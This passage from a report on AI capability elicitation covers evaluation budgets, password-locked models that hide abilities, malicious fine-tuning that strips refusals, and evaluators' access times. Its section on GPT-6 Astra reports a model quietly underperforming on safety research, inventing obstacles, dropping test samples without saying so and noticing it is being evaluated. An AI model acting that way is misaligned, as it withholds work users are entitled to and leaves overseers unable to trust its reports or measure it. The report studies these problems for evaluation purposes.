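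Preparation also requires a minimum amount of compute. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours: 1.7 to collect the successful attempts, 4.3 to train and 1.1 to test. An attacker with only 4 GPU-hours could not have done it. Workflow refinement takes about 2 GPU-hours per redesign, mostly to test whether the new version is better. Nine redesigns would have taken about 20 GPU-hours, well over the budget, and were no better than two.

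An attacker with many targets has more reason to invest in preparation than this experiment suggests. The 8 GPU-hours covered all 36 test tasks, or about $1 per task. For 360 similar tasks, repeated attempts would cost about ten times as much, but the attacker would pay for two redesigns only once.

The design is a good way to measure elicitation because the budget is small enough for another team to repeat the work and the development tasks are separate from the test tasks. It also shows that such improvements need little compute. Eight hours on an H100 comes to at most about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the fine-tuning threshold in California's SB 1047, which Wei and colleagues cite as a reason for studying fixed budgets.

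But the accounting is generous to the attacker. Wei and colleagues tried two lengths of self-training but counted only one against the budget, and they picked the best setting for each method after seeing the test results. With 36 tasks, each task changes the score by 2.8 percentage points, and the confidence intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. The budget also leaves out the work of the skilled people who built the tools for self-training and redesign. *The "Bubble" of Risk* calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" measure, which seems fair.

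The attacker was unrealistically weak in other respects, since a real one could browse the web, study the failures by hand or use a better training method. Wei and colleagues therefore present their methods as a small sample of what an attacker might try. None of the seven earlier cyber evaluations they reviewed had used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. At a minimum, they want evaluators to raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and to show that they have. They used a fixed budget to compare methods, but they advise against a fixed budget for attempts or rounds in a safety test.

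### Starting from a well-trained model

METR reached a more reassuring result in 2024, when it measured how much its own work added to OpenAI's existing training of GPT-4. It built agents on several versions of the model and ran them on 195 tasks, with 500,000 tokens per task. The tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult factual questions. METR had not used any of them to develop the agents.

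With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5% of tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. METR then rewrote the prompts, added better tools and used a fine-tuned copy of the model to choose each action, and success rose to 38%.

That last gain, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Each estimate has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so if we treat them as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 16 points. The result is therefore consistent with METR's work having no effect or raising the agent's success rate by more than half.

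METR found that the gain from OpenAI's training was large, comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's budget did not include that training, so a stated elicitation budget means little unless the evaluator also says which version of the model the work started from. A matched budget would favour a released model over a raw one, because a month of work on the raw model might go mostly on teaching it to follow instructions, while the same month on the released model could go on its scaffold and tools.

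METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before they test it. It tentatively suggested that dramatic improvements are not easy to find after that. If this were generally true, a modest elicitation budget would be enough for a well-trained model, and a modest safety margin could cover the remaining gap.

METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks that it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, which could exaggerate the differences between them. It had also spent little time on the raw model, so OpenAI's training may look more valuable than it was. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, and it left several obvious methods untried. Most of its tasks also did not test dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4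 on work similar to METR's tasks, and the possible gains may be larger in areas that a developer has neglected.

Extra work on a scaffold can also lower an agent's performance. METR ran the same model in its own simple scaffold and in two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one based on a method called ReAct. Both open-source agents did noticeably worse, although one had a large project behind it. An evaluator could therefore report many hours of engineering and still have a weaker agent than someone who wrote a short prompt.

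Other results have since made METR's tentative conclusion look too optimistic. The Naptime scaffold produced a much larger gain, also with a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, GPT-4 Turbo. Wei and colleagues gained 23 points for $36 with a similarly trained model, though mainly by allowing repeated attempts, which METR's tasks did not. The token limit is also outdated. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas AISI's 2026 tests found recent models still improving on cyber tasks at 50 million. The lesson about basic fine-tuning still holds, but the 8-point gain is a poor estimate of what elicitation can add today.

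### Training compute as a common unit

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Epoch AI used to compare enhancements of different kinds, is a ratio:

CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement. Both models should come from the same family and use their training compute efficiently.

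Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. With the tools, Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates.

CEG > (3.1 × 10^23) / (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 21

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so matching it would have taken an even larger model. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% of the original training compute. But the gain applies only to those tests. On general question answering, the lower bound was about 7, and translation did not improve significantly, even though the model had a translation tool.

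CEG can also measure the benefit of more fine-tuning data. OpenAI made WebGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that the extra demonstrations had a CEG of about 13. This gives an exchange rate between human work and computing power, which a budget with several components lacks, but only for one task and one set of demonstrations.

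METR's result can be converted in the same rough way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's post-training, which METR found comparable to the step between those models, would then have a CEG of about 10. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about 26 points, METR's extra 8 points would be equivalent to about doubling training compute, and a gain of 16 points to about quadrupling it. Either would fit within the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. But the calculation relies on only two models, and the estimates of their training compute are uncertain.

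Another of Epoch AI's estimates shows how sensitive such conversions are to the score gap between models. On a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and an agent method called LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent. If every 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, LATS has a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The CEG would have been about 1,800 if the gap between the two models had been 12 points, and about 150 if it had been 18. Epoch AI calls this estimate very uncertain.

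For a new ability, C′ may have no meaningful value, because a model without a scaffold can't operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, however much compute is used to train it. This is a serious problem for dangerous capability evaluations, which often concern tasks that a model can attempt only with tools. Outside evaluators also seldom have a family of models of different sizes on which to measure the effect of compute.

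CEGs also don't combine predictably. One team fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific text and got a CEG of more than 67 on two mathematics tests. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the CEG rose above 2,000. On science and engineering tests, the same addition raised it only from about 5 to just over 6. An evaluator who multiplied the gains from several enhancements could be wrong by a large factor.

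The compute figures in Epoch AI's survey are easier to use than the gains, and most of the methods needed no more than the 1% of training compute in Anthropic's first policy. Training on cleaned scientific text was an exception. It used about 10% of the original training compute, so an evaluator who stopped at 1% could have missed one of the largest gains in the survey. Like Wei and colleagues, Epoch AI counted only computing power, not the researchers' labour.

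### Hidden abilities and the number of examples

Researchers can test an elicitation budget properly only if they know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. The score with the password gave them a ceiling for comparison, which evaluators of ordinary models don't have.

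Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter carries less information than a worked answer and is easier to memorise.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one category of mathematics also unlocked the others, and demonstrations from one subject could unlock another even when each had its own password. This supports the claim, made in defence of small budgets, that many abilities share the same obstacles. But demonstrations from an area that Greenblatt and colleagues had never locked did little to unlock the locked areas, so an evaluator who trains only on harmless tasks might leave a dangerous ability hidden.

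The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, no matter how many examples they saw. If a score levels off as evaluators add data, the cause may therefore be the quality of the data. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which elicited dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

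When evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The model produces many answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code, but one version took 32,000 answers (50 rounds of 640), whereas a single good demonstration had often been enough. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed occasionally from the start. It worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer.

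These locks were fairly easy to open. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of them by fine-tuning models that had already been trained to do the task especially well. In a small experiment with models locked from the beginning of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. A model that hides an ability strategically might be even harder to unlock, for example because it never produces the behaviour that reinforcement learning is meant to reward. One demonstration is therefore an optimistic estimate of how many evaluators need.

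Wei and colleagues had 33 examples and saw little clear benefit. Their examples came from tasks the model could already solve, so they contained no skill that the model was failing to use.

### Resistance up to a stated budget

If a model never learned the dangerous knowledge, fine-tuning has to teach it, which takes far more data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents about hazardous biology from the training text. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on biology questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

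To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. They found that earlier safeguards, added after a model had been trained, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were much more resistant. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that their performance can improve under this attack but stays well below that of the unfiltered model.

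O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance to "up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens" of fine-tuning, and the claim does not cover more fine-tuning than that. Stating these limits is more honest than calling a model tamper-proof, because readers can compare the figures with what a particular attacker could manage.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At the roughly $4.50 per GPU-hour that Wei and colleagues paid for slightly older GPUs, each attack would cost about $150. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost.

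The 1% rule in Anthropic's first policy would have required a much larger test. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so fine-tuning with 1% of the training compute would have covered about 5.5 billion, or 18 times as many as their attack used. Their attack went through its collection of documents twice. To reach 5.5 billion tokens, they would have had to go through it about 36 times or find more text, and the model would probably have learned less and less from each repetition.

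O'Brien and colleagues think data is the main obstacle for an attacker. The collection they used has 24,453 documents, and its creators spent over $200,000 on it and on related datasets and tests. A comparable set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times as much as the computing, and take a good deal of expert time. Material about actual weapons would probably be harder to assemble. A budget that counts only GPU-hours would therefore leave out most of the cost of this attack. How much data quality affects the result is still unclear, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that question to later work.

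An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. An additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. Still, a claim that a model resists fine-tuning doesn't cover an attacker who also adds a search tool.

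In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they tested only small models that had not been trained to follow instructions and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They also doubt that filtering would work as well against harmful tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text, which don't depend on a small set of precise facts.

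### What a small data budget can miss

Greenblatt's locked models often recovered after one example, while O'Brien's filtered models still lagged after 300 million tokens. The tasks and models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it could help evaluators interpret their own results. If a handful of demonstrations suddenly improves performance, the model probably had the ability already. Slow improvement over millions of tokens suggests that the model is learning something new. If performance doesn't improve, the evaluator can't tell whether the ability is absent or the examples were too poor to bring it out.

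In the last case, adding more examples may not help. Suppose evaluators hire graduate students to write 1,000 demonstrations of a laboratory procedure, while a hostile state has 20 demonstrations written by people who have carried it out. If the students' demonstrations contain mistakes that the model learns to copy, the state may get a better model with less data. Giving every model the same budget of 1,000 student demonstrations would leave this flaw in every test.

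Evaluators can check for this by fine-tuning on two datasets of different quality and comparing the curves. If better data raises the score at every dataset size, they haven't reached the model's limit, and the attacker's data becomes the important unknown. They could also run their procedure on a password-locked model, using demonstrations of the same quality, to see how much of a known ability it recovers. Neither check would give them a state's private records. OpenAI took a more direct approach by fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, but such a test is still limited by the data the developer can obtain.

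## Case reports of limited staff, time and money

Real evaluations are limited by things such as how much time the developer allows, how many people are available, and whether any of them thinks of the right change to the scaffold. Experiments leave these limits out. Case reports include them, but each describes one team working on one or two models. The reports can show that a week was too short or that a cheap agent matched an expensive one, but not how often either happens.

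### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI carried out its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Even $1 million is about 28,000 times what the attacker in Wei and colleagues' study paid for 8 GPU-hours.

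The researchers used reinforcement learning, first rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. The biology training taught it to use a web browser more effectively and included a mix of public and private questions. Early tests had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

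They compared the result mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
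| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in experts' own lab procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. On the long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts' 20%. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so removing refusals probably doesn't take a seven-figure budget. The training on faulty procedures addressed a weakness in the model's ability, but the model still did worse than human experts on ProtocolQA.

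Training for hacking raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, and chance could explain the increase. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker, using a variant of the pass@k formula:

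pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

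The remaining hacking failures, as Wallace and colleagues describe them, make the result less reassuring. The agent wasted time on slow commands, made formatting errors when it used tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. The researchers consider these general weaknesses that more training in hacking would not fix, but some might count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines. The researchers also acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds, had fairly little training data and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and a seven-figure computing budget does not make up for these gaps.

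### Rivals that got less effort

OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models in general more dangerous. Its researchers did not have the capacity to give every rival the malicious fine-tuning they gave gpt-oss, so they tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without it. The rivals also had no browser in most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst case.

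OpenAI's main claim is that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get. By the reasoning in *Show Your Work*, the unequal effort supports this claim, because fine-tuning the rival models could only have made the addition look smaller. But the tests can't establish that gpt-oss was the most dangerous open model, even where it scored highest.

Wallace and colleagues also made a more equal comparison, using the released version of gpt-oss and giving no model a browser. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This is useful evidence about attackers with few resources, but it doesn't show which model would be most dangerous after a month of fine-tuning.

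The rival models also changed during the study. According to the gpt-oss model card (OpenAI, 2025), staff at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and their scores helped OpenAI conclude that gpt-oss would not be a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little. A developer therefore has to test its model against a fixed danger threshold as well as its competitors.

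### A review limited to 14 working days

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the study and details of the training data, and had a one-hour session to question the study's researchers. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had told reviewers to propose only changes that its staff could make within 14 business days, using data they could obtain. This limit made the advice practical, but it ruled out anything slow, such as commissioning a large set of new laboratory demonstrations. METR also had no remit to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights.

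By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 and partly addressed a ninth. The data on faulty laboratory procedures came from one of them. Another led OpenAI to fix problems with ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, and rerun all the models. Extra work can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, so evaluators who stop early can err in either direction.

OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". It told METR that it had registered internal thresholds beforehand for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't work out how much more the attacker would have needed to gain. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and says its conclusions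 did not change.

### METR's week with o1-preview

Unlike the developer in the gpt-oss study, outside evaluators of an unreleased model usually don't control the model or the timetable. METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and the stronger o1-preview on 3 September, and had to finish testing both by 9 September. These were early "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and METR's existing agents had been built for models that worked differently.

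METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Both models reasoned and planned well, and their scores rose substantially after a little work on the scaffold. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable. If scores are still rising quickly when access ends, the final score reflects the deadline more than the model's capabilities.

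A rough calculation shows how much a few more days might have mattered. One commentator on METR's o1 results considered what would follow if 70% of the failures were spurious. A METR researcher replied that METR uses "spurious" broadly, and that a little effort had fixed about half of such failures in earlier models. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, 42 of those failures are spurious, and evaluators can easily fix half of the 42, its score could rise from 40% to 61%. The same researcher reported that new scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release.

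A fixed number of days favours models that work well with last year's scaffold. Evaluators may spend all of that time learning how a new kind of model uses its tools, and new kinds of model seem the most likely to surprise them.

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. METR tested an earlier version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, also tested a pre-release version. They called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned that an updated version might give different results.

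### Three weeks, eight days, three days

Access times have varied a good deal since then. The table uses figures from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen compiled the list with help from an AI model and spot-checked it against the developers' and evaluators' reports.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
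| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers and evaluators don't publish how long their testing lasted, so these cases are not a representative sample. But they show that government testers can get as little as three working days with a leading model, whereas the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio had to divide its eight days between two versions of GPT-5.5.

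Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. It had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Declining was probably better than publishing a low score from hurried tests, which readers could have mistaken for evidence of safety. A rule that makes evaluators report a result once they have spent their budget should also let them report that the budget was too small.

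Calendar time also does not show how many people were working. METR reports both figures for two recent projects. In one, completed in March 2026, a single employee spent three weeks (three person-weeks) attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks (six person-weeks) on OpenAI's system. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. Both tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but an evaluator could describe a capability test in the same units.

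More money would not necessarily buy an outside evaluator more time with an unreleased model, because the evaluator depends on the developer for access. This applies even to METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would cover about 35 evaluations at the $2 million each that METR estimated in 2024, although it plans to spend much of the money on other work.

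### Seventeen hours against five hundred

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a March 2025 hacking competition that allows a rare comparison of expert hours. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, offered $7,500 in prizes for AI agents that could compete with human teams. The agents had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in code-breaking and software analysis. A week later, some entered a larger and harder competition called Cyber Apocalypse.

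| Agent | Preparation | First event, of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | Existing tool with new prompts | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan agent | Design from 2024 | 14 | 2 |

At the first event, an agent built in 17 hours scored the same as one built in 500. Under an evaluation rule that counted hours, the 500-hour agent would count as about 30 times better prepared. The 17 hours exclude the work that went into the existing tools on which the agent was built. Most of the changes were to the prompts, such as telling the model to inspect a task carefully and not to guess the answer.

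But the first event could hardly have shown any advantage from the extra work, because only one challenge was left unsolved. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. About two-thirds of those challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. That looks like a spurious failure, and a few days of engineering might have removed much of it. The 17-hour agent did not enter this event, so nobody can tell how much of CAI's lead came from its 500 hours.

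In earlier work, Palisade raised the top score on InterCode CTF, the high-school hacking benchmark that Wei and colleagues later used, to 92% in five weeks. Petrov and Volkov report that the first paper on the benchmark gave a top score of 40%, and they attribute both scores to GPT-4o. However, that paper dates from 2023 and OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, so the 40% probably came from an older model. Part of the 52-point rise may therefore be due to the change of model rather than the five weeks of work.

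Even so, ordinary methods nearly solved a benchmark that had looked far from solved. The timing of the gains would matter for setting a minimum budget. If most of them came in the first week, requiring five weeks would waste a good deal of expert time, but if they came in the last, a shorter effort would have missed them.

Results like these can also go out of date within a year. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than 2025's language models had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier study, also at RAND, participants had mostly struggled despite AI help. If agents now do more of the work themselves, tests with novices need to be rerun on new models, and a larger budget for testing last year's model would not have revealed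 the change.

### Paying for results instead of hours

Petrov and Volkov propose bounties to complement elicitation by an evaluator's own staff. A bounty can bring in people with different ideas, and the organiser pays only for success. Palisade had expected AI agents to solve about half of the challenges at the first event, based on early tests of its React&Plan agent, but four of the seven entrants solved 19 of 20.

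The competition is weaker evidence for crowdsourcing than it appears from those scores. One of the four agents that solved 19 challenges was Palisade's own, an existing coding tool with a suitable prompt. Outsiders therefore did no better than Palisade could do at little cost, though the contest may have encouraged Palisade to try. The winning work also cost more than the $7,500 in prize money. Even if the CAI team had won the whole prize, it would have earned $15 for each of its 500 developer-hours. CAI was a company with its own reasons to build the agent.

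A bounty sets the prize but not how much effort entrants put in. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for hacking, and none accepted. It also invited three researchers and two leading AI developers, and one of each took part. The other entrants joined without an invitation. A sponsor who gets few entries can't treat the best score as close to the model's limit, because the strongest teams may have spent their time on other work.

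UK AISI ran a different kind of bounty programme. It asked for proposals for new evaluations and for scaffolds that would improve agents' performance, and paid the applicants it chose. It extended the deadline because interest was greater than expected. Funding proposals gives the institute more control over the work, but it has to pick promising ideas before it knows how well they perform.

Neither kind of bounty fits every dangerous capability. A developer can't easily give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model, and nobody should run a public contest to improve a pathogen. For hacking tests on released models, though, a bounty is a good way to check whether an in-house budget was large enough. If an outsider with 17 hours easily beats a team that spent a month, the month was not enough. If nobody beats the team, the result is reassuring only to the extent that capable people tried.

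### Equal effort by evaluators, unequal effort by the model

Hours and dollars measure the evaluators' work, but the model's effort may vary from task to task. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for safety research. A project on testing models for sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

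OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks and published the results in November. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the researchers changed the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. They scored the work against a checklist hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

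The researchers then removed certain runs to see what might explain the difference.

| Runs included | Gap between framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| No open refusals | 5 points |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Refusals alone explain just one of the six points. The large drop in the last row suggests that ethical doubts were linked to the poor work, but doesn't prove that they caused it. Removing every run with doubts may also have removed the tasks that differed most between the two framings.

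IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. Excessive caution was the simplest explanation, though OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model had not written down. Several researchers quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* also interpreted the underperformance as discomfort with work that resembled misuse. Neel Nanda objected that a well-behaved model would have told the user it did not want to help. The motive affects how to fix the problem, but the score understates the model's ability whether the cause is caution or strategy.

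Suppose evaluators give Sol and Astra the same token budget, scaffold and number of expert days on a hacking test. If the test makes Astra hold back but not Sol, the same budget will elicit less effort from Astra, which could then look weaker even if it were the more capable hacker. OpenAI did not measure this on a dangerous capability evaluation, so the size of any effect is unknown. But those evaluations often involve the kind of work that seems to have raised Astra's doubts, such as developing exploits.

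A model can also waste the budget while helping the evaluators. If they use Astra to build a scaffold and it completes 10 items when it could have completed 16, they spend the same hours for five-eighths of the work. In some of OpenAI's cases, Astra left test samples out of a safety evaluation or narrowed an analysis of software exploits without clearly explaining why. Evaluators could then report a full week of effort on a test that the model had made smaller without their noticing.

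In everyday use, Astra's written reasoning rarely included a decision to underperform. thezvi quotes OpenAI's figures of 0.25% of requests for safety and alignment work and 0.11% for capabilities work. These are lower bounds, because Astra often underperformed without writing down a decision to do so. They come from one company's staff using one model, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

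Evaluators can check for this problem by using OpenAI's method of giving the model the same technical task under two descriptions. They should keep the higher score, since it is closer to what the model can do. Asking the model to be careful is a poor remedy, because this made Astra's gap 50% larger. Outside evaluators who test an early version may miss the problem, because the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning.

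Some tasks are hard to disguise, and models may recognise a test however evaluators describe it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its own tests much less informative.

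## How much of their effort evaluators disclose

Outsiders can check whether two models got the same elicitation budget only if the evaluators report how much effort they put into each. Developers publish most of what is known about their tests in the system cards (also called model cards or model reports) that accompany new models. These cards vary a lot in how much information they include about elicitation.

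### STREAM, a reporting standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report can satisfy each of the standard's 28 criteria fully, partially or not at all. Three of the criteria concern elicitation.

| Subject | For partial credit | For full credit |
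|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, and whether any was identical to the released one | If none was, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the evaluators tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in time spent, or why they did not try |
| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Much more detail, including the fine-tuning data, the temperature and the limits on tokens or time |

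If two reports met the last criterion in full, a reader could check whether the models had the same token limit. Comparing staff time would be harder, because STREAM mentions time only as a way to describe attempts to get around safeguards, and its criterion on elicitation methods doesn't call for reporting the hours spent on prompts and scaffolds.

The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for that criterion, which describes an invented model, does include hours. It lists six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, 120 hours of outside red-teaming and 40 hours of expert advice. At 40 hours a week, the six researchers would have worked 1,920 hours in total, but a developer could leave that figure out of its report and still get full credit.

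STREAM also gives credit for reporting results under alternative conditions, such as with and without tools. Such comparisons fall short of the capability curves that AISI recommends, and a developer that made none can get full credit by explaining why.

The standard covers how well evaluators report a test, not how well they run it. A developer that spent a single afternoon on elicitation could score highly under the standard if it described that work in enough detail. Readers would at least know that a model's low score on the test was weak evidence that it lacked the capability.

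*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object.

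None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation for any test. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. Each report included some details that the others lacked, so the companies could improve by copying one another. All three researchers had helped write the STREAM checklist, and a different checklist might have produced a different ranking.

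In one case, the format of a test may have hidden a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been close to its ceiling for both models. If so, more elicitation would not have separated their scores, so readers need to know the test format as well as the elicitation budget.

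### What system cards contain

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers in November 2025. It found information about elicitation for three of them:

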